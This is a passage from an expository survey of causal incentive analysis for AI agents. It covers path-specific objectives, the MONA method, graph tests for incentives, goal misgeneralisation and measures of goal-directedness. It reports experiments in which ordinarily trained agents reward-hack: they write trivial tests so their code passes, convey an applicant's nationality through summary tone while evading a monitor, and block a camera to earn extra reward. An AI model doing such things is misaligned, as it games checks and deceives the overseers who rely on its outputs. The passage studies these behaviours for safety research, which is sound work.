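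Over 100 random seeds, preferences drifted more slowly under all three ways of setting the default. The recommenders lost no meaningful accuracy, and training took less than 15 per cent longer. But even a recommender that chose articles at random changed preferences somewhat, and an accurate one changed them faster because it showed the same topics more often. The simulation's rules guarantee some drift, so the experiment shows that instability can make the method fail, but it doesn't show how common instability is among real users.

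### What experiments cannot supply

To build the redesigned recommender, the designer has to know how often a settled user would click on a heated post, but the logs contain no such cases. To measure this, an experimenter would need some way to keep users settled while they looked at the post.

Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding a recommender for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences, so that the system gains nothing by changing the user's opinions. They warn that the model must predict what the *original* user would click. A model trained on the running example's logs would predict 0.9 for heated posts. The diagram would have no path through the user's changed state, but the system would keep agitating people because the model's predictions already include the effect of agitation. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model on posts offered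 one at a time, which excludes the effects of earlier posts. That would not help in this example, because a single post agitates its reader before the click.

The problem is worse in tasks with several steps, where even an experimenter who could set every variable might not be able to compute the objective. Farquhar and colleagues cite a 2005 theorem by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, which implies that experiments cannot identify a path-specific effect if the decision affects a variable that influences the outcome along both a path included in the effect and a path excluded from it. The non-delicate part of the state is usually such a variable, because it affects later rewards both directly and through the delicate part.

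Suppose a recommender shows a user a post today and is scored on whether the user clicks tomorrow. Half of all users finish the post, whether it is calm or heated. Those who finish it become agitated, and users click tomorrow if and only if they finished the post and are agitated. The designer is happy for the system to gain clicks by getting posts read, but not by agitating users. With the calm post as the default, the score for the heated post depends on both whether a user would finish the heated post and whether the same user would be agitated after the calm one.

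No experiment can establish both facts, because each user sees only one post. If the same people would finish either post, the heated post scores 0.5, the same as the calm one. But the people who would finish the heated post might be exactly those who would abandon the calm one. None of them would be agitated after the calm post, so the heated post would score 0. If heated posts also earned a bonus of 0.1 for an unrelated reason, the heated post would be optimal in the first case (0.6 to 0.5) and the calm one in the second (0.5 to 0.1), even though every experiment would give the same results in both cases.

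Farquhar and colleagues note that the objective can be computed with further assumptions about how such counterfactuals relate, and that a designer can safely make those assumptions in a simulator. Because she wrote the simulator's functions, she can run it twice with the same noise and different posts. But she cannot learn from experiments whether real users resemble the simulated ones in this respect. In some cases, weaker assumptions may at least put bounds on the answer.

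A wrong estimate does not bring the incentive back as long as the estimate does not depend on the agent's action, but it can lead the agent to choose the wrong post. The designer must also draw the causal graph, find a way to observe states such as beliefs, and decide which variables are delicate. Farquhar and colleagues regard this last task as a complicated ethical decision.

### Leaving out the whole future

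A more recent method avoids these counterfactuals by removing every path through later rewards. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models and a gridworld. The paper addresses *multi-step reward hacking*, where an agent earns a high reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps, none of which is enough by itself. An overseer may see nothing wrong with any of the steps.

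MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". An ordinary reinforcement learning agent in state $s_i$ chooses the action $a_i$ that maximises its immediate reward plus the later rewards it expects,

$$r(s_i, a_i) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j > i} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\Big],$$

where $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. A MONA agent maximises only

$$r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i).$$

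Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's *approval*, an estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing the action's consequences. The agent can therefore still learn long plans, but only by relying on the overseer's foresight.

In the ordinary agent's diagram, an action affects the next state, which affects the state after that, and every state affects a reward. By the path test, the diagram therefore admits an instrumental control incentive on all later states and rewards. In the MONA agent's diagram, later rewards are not utilities for the current action, so no path through later states leads to a utility. The agent can have an incentive to control only the immediate result of its action, the immediate reward, and the approval. It may still gain by misleading the overseer about that action, but not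 by preparing a trick for a later step.

Farquhar and colleagues point out that the recommender rewarded for predicted clicks is a special case of MONA with no reward from the environment. A path-specific objective still counts later rewards, so the designer has to list the delicate variables and estimate their default values. MONA requires neither step, but it needs an overseer who can judge in advance whether an action is useful.

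### Results against ordinary reinforcement learning

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three environments and gave both the same step-by-step rewards in each comparison.

| Environment | Possible trick | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing tests, then code that must pass them | Write tests that are correct but trivial | Learns the trick | Writes code that does better on independent tests |
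| Summarising a loan application, then deciding from the summary | Hide the applicant's nationality in the summary | Learns the trick | Does not use nationality |
| Pushing one box into a hole in front of a camera | Block the camera and push in two boxes | Learns the trick | Pushes in one box |

The first two environments used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash language model. In the programming task, the model earned a small reward for valid and correct tests and a larger one for code that passed them. The researchers told it to act as a "bad programmer" because it was otherwise too good at such problems to improve much. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent often wrote the same trivial test ten times. When asked for a function to sort a list, it wrote a test with a list already in order and code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent's code sorted the list. Over ten random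 seeds, MONA earned less of the measured reward but did better on the independent tests.

In the loan task, the correct decision always matched the applicant's nationality, and it matched the sign of the applicant's cash flow 70 per cent of the time. A decision scored 1 if correct and −1 if not, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$. MONA scored about 0.4. Ordinary training scored higher, although a monitor that checked the summaries for references to nationality found almost none. The ordinarily trained agent had learned to write less favourable summaries for English applicants than for Welsh ones.

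To confirm this, the researchers changed only the nationality in each application. The ordinary agent's score fell sharply, but MONA's did not. This directly tests whether a policy responds to a variable, in the sense defined earlier for response incentives. It is less clear that the monitor caused the agent to hide nationality. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the ordinary agent still hid it. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training.

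In the camera task, the episode ends when the camera sees a box enter the hole, so an agent can earn more reward by first blocking the camera's view with a box. Agents with longer planning horizons did this, but an agent that planned one step ahead with good approval did not. When Farquhar and colleagues started training from a policy that always blocked the camera, MONA training removed this behavior, so MONA's success was not just due to the agent failing to discover the trick.

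### Approval and its price

These results depend on keeping outcomes out of the approval. In another version of the loan task, a fixed copy of the model made the loan decision using the summary, and the approval was based on the score of that decision. The agent again learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. This approval restores a causal path from the summary through the decision to the agent's utility. Farquhar and colleagues therefore expect that the overseer should usually predict how useful an action will be without observing what follows. An overseer who based the approval on the final outcome would recreate ordinary reinforcement learning.

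How much performance MONA loses depends on the overseer's foresight. If the overseer's approval equals the expected future reward under an optimal policy, MONA finds an optimal policy. If it equals the expected future reward if an expert took over after the agent's action, MONA does at least as well as the expert. But the agent will not learn a good strategy if the overseer cannot see why it is good. The paper's example is "Move 37", a winning move by the Go program AlphaGo that at first looked like a blunder to top players. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and advised developers to improve their monitoring first.

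The method also cannot prevent tricks that need only one step. In the programming task, the agent could write code that just lists the expected answer to each test. Multi-step tricks can also still occur without an incentive for them, because the first step might earn approval for some other reason and leave the agent able to complete the trick. This is the same side-effect problem as in the recommender example, although Farquhar and colleagues think such accidents are much less dangerous than a deliberate search for tricks.

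In the main versions of the two language tasks, a fixed language model gave the approval by scoring the agent's first step against written criteria. In the camera task, the researchers computed the approval from a policy already known to be good. Practical systems would have to rely on less perfect overseers, so *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tests learned approval in the camera task. The original experiment's published data show that ordinary training led to the trick in 91.5 per cent of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7 per cent. MONA with ideal approval never led to the trick, and led to the intended behaviour in 99.9 per cent of cases. Heath then replaced the ideal approval with classifiers trained to recognise intended behaviour and tricks. In the best run, the agent never used the trick but did the task as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time.

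That run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most of Heath's settings had only one run each. As Heath acknowledges, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat, so the agent may have shown no tricks only because it had learned very little.

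## What a diagram can establish and what it leaves to the modeller

MONA, path-specific objectives and the counterfactual oracle are all designed to remove an incentive by removing causal paths. The assurance this gives depends on what the graph tests prove and whether the diagram matches the system.

### Ruling an incentive out and finding one

If a diagram lacks the path an incentive requires, no model with that graph has the incentive, even if click rates are unmeasured or users' habits change after the system's release. If the path is present, the diagram shows only that some model with that graph has the incentive. That model may be an artificial one from the completeness proofs, which need not resemble the system being studied.

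The graph alone can support a safety claim that an incentive is absent. To claim that a particular recommender has an incentive to agitate its users, the modeller also needs click rates.

Designers want some incentives to be present, such as an incentive to respond to a shutdown instruction. A diagram can rule out such an incentive but can't establish that it exists. Carey, Lee and Evans (2024), in *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems*, point out that if no path leads from an instruction to an observation worth using, some optimal policy ignores the instruction. If there is such a path, whether the incentive exists depends on the numerical values in the model. For example, the agent with its own harm detector has the same diagram whether or not the detector is accurate enough to make the human's instruction unnecessary.

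A designer who wants to rule out an incentive but is unsure whether one ordinary variable affects another should draw the arrow between them. A graph with the arrow also covers models in which the influence is absent, because the second variable's function can ignore the extra input. Any incentive that this graph rules out is therefore also absent from those models. However, adding arrows can reduce the number of incentives a graph rules out.

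Information links don't follow this rule, because an extra link gives the agent new policies to choose from. In the stop-or-go example, adding a link from harm to the decision removes the response incentive on the human's instruction. A designer who drew that link for an agent that cannot observe harm would wrongly conclude that the agent didn't need the instruction.

No test that uses only the graph can compare the strength of incentives. Suppose a recommender's posts affect how amused and how agitated a user is, and both affect clicks. The two variables have the same arrows, so any such test must treat them alike. Yet their effects can differ widely. In one model, amusement adds 0.3 to the click rate and agitation adds 0.01. Swapping these effects gives another model with the same graph, in which agitation matters thirty times as much as amusement.

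### Same data, different incentives

The functions can stay unknown, but the arrows have to be causal, as the fuel gauge and the recommender's click table illustrated. Everitt and colleagues argue this in an appendix, using two pairs of abstract diagrams. Within each pair, the variables have the same joint distribution under every policy, but the incentives differ.

The diagrams in one pair differ only in whether a variable $X$ has an arrow to the utility. Suppose, as an invented example, that a delivery robot can take a shortcut through an office, where a motion alarm $X$ sounds exactly when the robot comes through. In one version, the alarm brings a guard who delays the robot, and in the other, nobody responds.

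| Route and alarm | Robot's utility if a guard responds | Robot's utility if nobody responds |
|---|---|---|
| Long way round, alarm silent | 0 | 0 |
| Shortcut, alarm sounds | 1 | 1 |
| Shortcut, alarm silent | 2 | 1 |

Only the first two rows occur, whatever policy the robot follows, so logs from the two versions would look identical. If a guard responds, the alarm has value of control, because a robot that could silence it would earn 2. It also has an instrumental control incentive, because the utility would change from 1 to 2 if the robot took the shortcut but the alarm behaved as though the robot had gone the long way. If nobody responds, the alarm has neither. A designer who drew her diagram from the logs might leave out the arrow from the alarm to the utility, and would then miss that the robot would benefit from a broken alarm.

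The other pair differs in the direction of an arrow upstream of the decision. Suppose the robot can see whether the office door is open before it chooses a route. Taking a shortcut through an open door earns 1, trying a locked door earns −1, and going the long way round earns 0. A panel beside the door shows "on" exactly when the door is open, which is half the time. If the panel is a switch that controls the lock, flipping it changes the robot's route, so the panel has a response incentive. It also has value of control, since always leaving it on would raise the robot's average from 0.5 to 1. If the panel is only an indicator light, changing it doesn't affect the door or the robot, so it has neither property.

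All four diagrams satisfy the older standard of Heckerman and Shachter, which requires only that everything the decision affects descend from it. More logs would not settle which diagram is right, even if the robot chose its routes at random. To settle that, someone would have to interfere with the alarm or the panel, or find out how the building works.

### Choosing the variables and the boundary

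A diagram can also mislead by leaving something out. If the designer of the recommender in the running example omits the user's mood, the diagram shrinks to one arrow from the post to the click. This diagram is correct for posts and clicks, and the system still has an incentive to agitate people, but the diagram no longer has a node that could show that incentive.

Omitting a common cause is a more serious error, because the definition of a SCIM requires the noise terms to be independent. In the grade prediction example, race had no value of information once the predictor could see the applicant's high school. But if parental income affects both which school a student attends and how well the student does at university, the school is a collider between race and income, and observing it opens the path race → school ← income → grade. If one group seldom attends North, a member of that group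 who does attend probably has richer parents, so knowing the student's race helps to predict the grade. A diagram without income would wrongly imply that race has no value of information.

The modeller also decides what counts as the agent. In the recommender simulation by Krueger and colleagues, the training procedure regularly replaced the worst recommenders with copies of the best. Suppose each recommender learns only from the next click. If the decision is a single recommendation and the utility is the next click, no path from decision to utility runs through the user's later preferences. But the copying selects whole recommenders by their performance over several steps. If the decision is instead the choice of recommender, the diagram has a path through those preferences, and only this diagram predicts a drift towards recommenders that make users predictable. The actor-critic system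 raised the same difficulty, and the next section describes an attempt to locate agents by experiment.

Causal influences can also appear or disappear while a system runs, which Everitt and colleagues say causal diagrams struggle to express. For example, an off switch works only until somebody cuts its wire. The modeller can draw every arrow that might ever be active and let the functions determine when each one is active. The switch and the state of the wire would then both have arrows to the shutdown event. Such a diagram is correct but rules out less, because a path may consist of arrows that are never active together, as happened with the combined diagram of the counterfactual oracle.

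### The arrow that nobody drew

A serious objection is that the tests give assurance only when a path is missing from the diagram, and a path can be missing because the designer failed to think of it. An exploit that surprises her very likely uses an influence she didn't draw, so the analysis would be least reliable for the exploits she most needs it to catch.

Everitt and colleagues accept that the modeller must know the causal relationships, and note that all causal modelling has this problem. They argue that incentive design suffers from it less, because many of the arrows follow directly from how the designer built the agent and its objective. This argument applies to some kinds of arrow more than others.

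| Arrow | Example for a recommender | How the designer could know that it is absent |
|---|---|---|
| Into the decision | The user's location → the post | She chose the inputs |
| Into the utility | The user's mood → the score | She wrote the scoring formula |
| Between the system and its users | The post → the user's mood | From experiments or knowledge of people |
| From the system to its own machinery | The post → the program that counts clicks | From security testing |

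The reply works for the first two rows but is weak for the others. A designer who prevents an incentive by keeping a variable out of the utility therefore has a better argument than one who assumes that the agent cannot influence the variable. MONA is a good example of keeping a variable out of the utility, because its training code never uses later rewards to judge an earlier action. The counterfactual oracle partly relies on the weaker argument, because its design assumes that answers cannot affect the coin or the machine that checks them.

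Even the scoring formula is only as reliable as the computer that runs it. Players can make *Super Mario* run arbitrary code, using a path from their moves to the score that nobody wrote into the rules. MONA also relies on the computer, because it assumes that the agent cannot overwrite the record of the overseer's approval.

For a grade predictor whose only output is a number, a careful designer can probably list every arrow that matters. This is much less likely for an agent that writes and runs its own programs, and it becomes less likely still as agents get better at finding routes that their designers overlooked. For such agents, each missing arrow is best read as a condition that engineers have to keep true, for instance by isolating the scoring program. If a designer followed the rule for doubtful arrows and drew them all, the diagram would admit an incentive to tamper, and she would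 have to show by other means that the incentive is absent or too weak to matter.

### Diagrams with several decisions

The tests so far apply to a single decision, but most reinforcement learning agents make many. Farquhar and colleagues held the later policies fixed. With these fixed, a missing path still rules out an instrumental control incentive, but the analysis does not show how later decisions would adapt to a change in the first.

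Van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, proved the first complete graph test for several decisions. It covers value of information and requires the diagram to be *soluble*. To check this, one gives each decision $D^i$ an extra parent $\Pi^i$, which stands for the rule that the agent follows at that decision. The diagram is soluble if the decisions can be put in an order such that, for every $i$,

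$$\Pi^{<i} \perp \mathbf{U}(D^i) \mid \mathbf{Fa}(D^i).$$

Here $\Pi^{<i}$ contains the rules for the decisions earlier in the order, $\mathbf{U}(D^i)$ contains the utilities downstream of $D^i$, and $\mathbf{Fa}(D^i)$ contains $D^i$ and its observations. In a soluble diagram, the agent can find its best choice at each decision without knowing which rules governed the earlier ones, so one can solve the problem by working backwards from the last decision. An agent that remembers all its earlier observations and decisions always has a soluble diagram, and so do some agents that forget some of them.

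The loan task from the MONA experiments has an insoluble diagram. The model summarises an application and then decides from the summary alone, which gives the arrows application → summary → decision → score and application → score. What a negative summary implies about the applicant depends on how the model writes summaries, so the best decision rule depends on the summary rule. The best summary rule in turn depends on how the model will interpret the summary when it decides, so neither rule can be optimised first.

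For a soluble diagram, the test for value of information removes nonrequisite information links one at a time, since removing one can make another nonrequisite. It stops when none are left, and the result doesn't depend on the order of removal. Nilsson and Lauritzen proposed this test in 2000 and showed that it was sound. Van Merwijk and colleagues later proved that an ordinary variable observed at a decision has value of information there, in at least one model, if and only if its link remains.

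The completeness proof needs new models because a later decision can make up for an earlier one. Suppose a morning worker and an evening worker both see a coin toss, and their team scores a point if the evening worker reports it correctly. The morning worker gains nothing by seeing the coin, because the evening worker can report it anyway.

A game with the same structure as the proof's solution uses a coin flip and two sealed envelopes, one for heads and one for tails, each containing a random bit. The morning worker opens one envelope. The evening worker, who knows how the coin landed, sees which envelope is open and the bit inside, then names an envelope and states its bit. The team gets one point if the stated bit is correct and another if the named envelope matches the coin. The evening worker can be certain only of the bit in the open envelope, so the team is sure of both points only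 if the morning worker opens the matching one. If the morning worker cannot see the coin, the best average score is 1.75. Half the time the open envelope matches and the team gets 2 points. Otherwise, the evening worker does best by naming the matching envelope and guessing its bit, which earns 1.5 points on average.

The theorem does not cover an agent's memory of its own decisions. If $D$ has an arrow to $D'$ and both have arrows to the utility, the test keeps the arrow from $D$ to $D'$. But the agent can always make the same best choice at $D$, so it does not need to remember what it chose.

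For settings with several decisions, Van Merwijk and colleagues also leave response incentives, value of control and instrumental control incentives to future work. Their theorem therefore does not fill the gap in the multi-step analysis of reward tampering.

In 2020, Sanghack Lee and Elias Bareinboim published a test that identifies some observations in insoluble diagrams that have no value of information. Carey and colleagues prove that one of the test's conditions is necessary. Roughly, this condition requires the outcome to be independent of the rules behind certain decisions, given those decisions and the agent's other observations. If no observation in a diagram can meet the condition, and every decision and observation passes the basic single-decision checks, every observation has value of information in some model.

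Their simplest example has the same graph as the loan task. If the application is a fair coin flip and the score is 1 when the final decision matches it, an agent that can read its own summary always scores 1. If it can't read the summary, it averages 0.5.

Carey and colleagues could not extend the proof to the test's remaining conditions, because agents can pass information along unexpected routes. In one of their models, the agent's best expected utility is 10.99 if it observes a certain random bit at its last decision and 10.95 if it does not, so the observation has value. They then add two intermediate decisions. At the first, the agent can send a bit, and at the second, it can send 0 if that bit equals the random one and 1 if it differs. At its last decision, the agent recovers the random bit by comparing the two messages, and it gets 11 without observing the bit directly. Whether Lee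 and Bareinboim's test is complete remained open.

### Building diagrams from parts and from values

*The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) extends the SCIM to support the construction of larger models. In the extension, earlier variables can limit the agent's options. A model can also have inputs with no distribution of their own, so that another model can supply them.

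Benthall and Lujan's first example is a consumer who lives for two periods. In the first she has savings $b_1$ and income $y_1$, spends $c_1$ and keeps $a_1 = b_1 + y_1 - c_1$, which grows with interest to $b_2 = R a_1$. The second period takes $b_2$ as its input, so one can solve it for every value of $b_2$ and use the results to solve the first. Benthall and Lujan show that their models can be joined and split in this way, and that splitting a sequence of decisions reduces the computation needed to solve it.

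A *structural causal decision process* repeats such a model over time, with a discount factor that may vary. According to Benthall and Lujan, these processes can express strictly more than partially observable Markov decision processes, the standard model of an agent with incomplete information, because they do not assume that the agent forms its beliefs rationally. A modeller can include the agent's memory formation in the causal graph, which gives her more freedom in choosing the agent's boundary. The paper covers only single agents.

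Combining two models can create an incentive that neither has alone. A model of how posts affect moods has no utility node, and a model of how moods affect clicks has no decision node, so neither admits an instrumental control incentive on mood. Joining them creates the path post → mood → click from decision to utility, so the combined model does admit one. An auditor who approved each part separately would miss this incentive.

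Vassend (2026), in *A Causal Markov Condition for Value*, uses causal structure to decide what a utility function should depend on. In an ordinary causal graph, a variable is independent of its non-descendants given its parents. The proposed condition for value reverses the direction. Given a variable's children, its value should not depend on any other variable that isn't one of its ancestors. The value of $x$ given $y$ is defined by subtraction,

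$$u(x \mid y) = u(x, y) - u(y).$$

For example, an antibiotic affects symptoms and may cause an adverse reaction, and some patients have a risk factor for that reaction. Once we know whether the symptoms eased and whether the reaction occurred, the risk factor should make no further difference to the value of giving the drug.

Vassend proves that, under mild assumptions, subtraction is the only definition of conditional value that works for a utility scale with no fixed zero or unit. Vassend also gives a counterpart of d-separation for value, shows that it is sound and complete, and provides an algorithm that builds influence diagrams from causal information.

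All of this requires *value sufficiency*, which means that if two variables share an effect, the diagram must include that effect. Someone may value orange juice independently of a medicine until she learns that together they cause a nasty side effect. The diagram then needs a node for the side effect.

The condition is a proposal about what a rational person's utilities should look like, whereas the utility of a trained system is whatever its developers programmed. The condition could help a designer draw the human's utility in a shutdown problem, where she must decide which outcomes matter to the human. But the method takes the causal graph as given, so it cannot reveal a side effect she has overlooked.

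## Whether trained systems follow the incentives in the diagram

Even a correct diagram describes only what optimal policies do. A trained system may do worse than the best policy, and it may have learned to pursue something other than the reward in the utility node. Everitt and colleagues treat incentives as one of several influences on behaviour, alongside limited computation, the choice of learning algorithm and the agent's interface with its environment.

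Predictions about a suboptimal system are safer when the incentive is strong, though the graph doesn't show how strong an incentive is. In the running example, the heated post's click rate is 0.4 higher than the calm one's, so a system that always shows the same post and falls short of the optimum by less than 0.4 must be showing the heated one. If agitating users raised the click rate by only 0.001, a system could forgo that gain and still be close to optimal. This argument assumes that the system scores well on the utility in the diagram, and a more serious objection is that this assumption may be false.

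### Reward as a training signal

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward adjusts a system during training rather than giving it a goal. A reinforcement learning algorithm makes the actions that led to reward more likely by strengthening whatever computations produced them, and those computations need not represent reward.

In one of Turner's examples, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a bin. This strengthens the robot's tendency to recognise trash and carry it to the bin. The robot might later learn that the button causes these changes. If it then pressed the button, it would become more likely to press it again, but its training has given it no reason to want that. However, a diagram with the button's signal as the utility admits an instrumental control incentive on the button, and an optimal policy may well press the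 button if the robot can reach it.

Proofs that some learning algorithms converge to a policy that maximises reward assume that the agent keeps trying every action in every state, as the proof for Q-learning did. A real robot that tried everything would soon destroy itself, so these proofs do not refute Turner. Turner answers the objection that training selects for systems with high reward by arguing that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies high reward. If the goal in a training maze is the only red object, training favours systems that seek red objects as much as systems that seek reward.

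Turner limits the argument to methods that adjust a policy directly towards higher reward without a model of the environment. These include policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE.

*Goal misgeneralisation* happens when a system keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on a platform game where a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end.

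In the training levels, running right and going to the coin are both optimal. A response incentive on the coin's position would require every optimal policy to respond to it, and always running right does not, so the training model lacks this incentive even though its graph admits it. The incentive definitions therefore don't wrongly imply that the agent will seek the coin. But they also don't determine which of the two policies training will produce, and a designer would need to know that before moving the coin.

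One part of Turner's argument has weakened since 2022. Turner argued that a system would acquire other aims before it had any concept of reward, so training would have no reward-seeking thoughts to strengthen. But language models are trained on text about reward, and about AI systems that pursue it, before reinforcement learning begins. Turner has accepted this point, but still does not expect ordinary training to make reward itself a system's main goal.

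### Finding the agent by experiment

Part of the disagreement concerns which system the diagram describes. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose to settle this by experiment. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit is an agent, because it would set different prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

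Their main example is a mouse on an icy strip of three squares. It starts in the middle and chooses left or right. It moves the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7,$$

and going left gets it with probability 0.3. If the experimenters now put the cheese on the right only one time in ten, these figures swap, and a mouse that has learned about the change goes left.

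To represent such experiments, Kenton and colleagues give every variable a companion *mechanism* node, which stands for the rule that produces the variable. The mechanism of a decision is its policy. An arrow from the cheese's mechanism to the mouse's policy means the policy changes when the rule for placing the cheese changes. These arrows run from consequences back to the decision, opposite to the ordinary causal arrows.

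Further experiments separate goals from means. If the experimenters make the mouse's position irrelevant to whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops adapting to how slippery the ice is, so its position was only a means to getting the cheese. To check that the mouse's choice is a decision, they cut the choice's effects. The mouse's policy should then stop responding to where the cheese is placed, because no choice makes any difference.

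Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions, including that agents respond optimally to every change the experimenters make. So a real mouse that adapted slowly or badly could fail the test.

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adapt its behavior if its actions affected the world differently. By this definition, a thermostat is not an agent, because it would not adapt if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Similarly, they count the process of reinforcement learning as an agent, but generally not the fixed policy it produces.

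This answers half of Turner's objection. If the person with the button had rewarded something else, training would have produced a different robot. A diagram with reward as the utility therefore describes the training process and shows which behaviour that process tends to favour. It does not show what the robot will do once training stops and its surroundings change. A language model is harder to classify, because it can adapt to a change described in its prompt even though its parameters are fixed.

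The experiments also show a weakness in the graph tests. A recommender rewarded for predicted clicks can keep agitating its users if its developers fitted the prediction model to past clicks, although no path in its diagram shows this. Mechanism nodes make the path visible, because a change in how people react to posts would change the fitted model and therefore the recommender's policy. Kenton and colleagues consider this a form of goal-directed influence on the user and say it casts doubt on graphical incentive analysis. They conclude that the analysis is reliable only when decisions' mechanisms are the only ones that depend on other mechanisms.

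The test gives wrong results when its assumptions fail. If a robot and a person share one utility, as in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, it classifies them as a single agent. It can also miss an agent whose decision affects its utility only because another agent reacts to its policy. The result also depends on which variables the experimenters include. If they leave out the real utility, the test labels the variables that cause it as utilities instead.

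In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) raise the more basic problem that Kenton and colleagues do not define what makes a variable a mechanism. One can describe the mouse's causal structure with mechanism nodes or with ordinary variables only, and the test finds an agent in just one of these descriptions. MacDermott and colleagues also object that nobody could apply the test in practice.

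### Degrees of goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues measure how well they can predict a system's decisions by assuming it has a particular goal, expressed as a utility function. They compare two predictions. In the first, all options are equally likely. In the second, the system favours options with higher expected utility, to whatever degree best fits its behaviour. The system is goal-directed towards that utility to the extent that the second prediction is more accurate than the first.

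For the recommender, let $\pi_\beta$ be a policy that shows each post with probability proportional to $e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d]}$, where a larger $\beta$ means a stronger preference for clicks. With two posts, the advantage over guessing at random is

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\log_2 \pi_\beta(D) - \log_2 \tfrac{1}{2}\right]$$

at the best-fitting $\beta$. A system that always shows the heated post scores 1 bit, the maximum. One that shows it three times out of four scores about 0.19 bits, and one that picks posts at random scores 0. If posts had no effect on clicks, both predictions would be the same and every system would score 0.

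The measure applies to imperfect systems, but a high score doesn't prove that the system pursues the goal being measured. The system that always shows heated posts also scores 1 bit for the goal of showing as many heated posts as possible. To tell the two goals apart, researchers have to test the system in a situation where each goal would lead it to show different posts, much as they separated two goals in the platform game by moving the coin.

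In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues (2025) study how fully language models use their abilities towards a goal in the prompt. They estimate a model's abilities on subtasks, then compare its performance on a whole task with what those abilities would allow. For example, a model that can measure something accurately by repeating the measurement, but stops after one try, is not using its full ability. They tested models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on tasks that involve gathering information, mental effort and carrying out plans. Most of the models were not fully goal-directed, and prompts meant to motivate them had only a moderate effect.

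This is direct evidence against treating a language model as an optimiser, even for a plainly stated goal. The evidence comes from models from early 2025, and later models may use their abilities more fully.

### What a competent agent must have learned

Other results weaken the assumption of optimality to a bound on the agent's *regret*, its shortfall from the best possible performance. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that if an agent's regret stays bounded when its environment changes, then for almost all environments, an approximate causal model can be reconstructed from the policies the agent adopts after each change. The reconstruction is exact if the agent is optimal, and its error grows in proportion to the regret when the regret is small.

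An invented case shows how the proof extracts causal facts from choices. An agent must guess whether a hidden variable $Y$ is 1 or 0 and scores 1 if it is right. Normally $Y$ is 1 with probability 0.8. An experimenter tells the agent that she will leave $Y$ alone with probability $q$ and otherwise set it to 0. An optimal agent guesses 1 when $0.8q$ is above one half, so it switches its guess at $q = 0.625$. An observer who sees where it switches can calculate that $Y$ is normally 1 with probability $1/(2 \times 0.625) = 0.8$.

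An agent whose regret can be up to 0.05 may switch anywhere between about 0.594 and 0.656, so the observer's estimate falls between 0.76 and 0.84. To test whether another variable $X$ causes $Y$, the observer repeats the procedure with $X$ forced to different values. If the switching point shifts, $X$ affects $Y$.

Richens and Everitt also tested such a reconstruction on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden variables, and measured how its errors depended on the agent's regret. The converse of their theorem also holds, so an accurate causal model is enough to find low-regret policies for any objective over the same variables.

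The theorem covers only tasks where the decision does not affect the environment, such as classification. This limit matters for incentives because in these tasks an agent cannot have an instrumental control incentive on anything but the utility. The theorem therefore excludes the recommender and every example of reward tampering. Richens and Everitt expected that they could remove the restriction, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper that, according to its title, obtains the result "even under mediation", that is, for decisions that affect the environment.

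Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider agents whose actions do change the world. Their agent can reach many different goals in one fixed environment, and a goal can be a sequence of up to $n$ subgoals. For each goal, its chance of success is at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible. Let $P$ be the probability that an action in some state leads to some next state. Then the agent's policy determines an estimate $\hat P$ with

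$$|\hat P - P| \leq \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For $P = 0.5$ and $n = 51$, the error is at most 0.10 if the agent is optimal and at most 0.14 if it succeeds half as often as an optimal agent. With $n = 201$, the bound for the less successful agent falls to 0.07. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent that can carry out long plans must have learned an accurate model, even if it often fails.

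The proof uses either-or goals, which require the agent to choose one half to attempt. Suppose a robot pushes a stiff door ten times, and the door opens each time with probability 0.7. The experimenter asks the robot to open the door either at least $k$ times or fewer than $k$ times, and to show by its first move which it will attempt. An optimal robot attempts "at least $k$" for every $k$ up to 7 and "fewer than $k$" from 8 onwards, which shows that the probability is close to 0.7.

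Experiments also tested the idea on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents. The extracted model was still accurate on average, and it became more accurate as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

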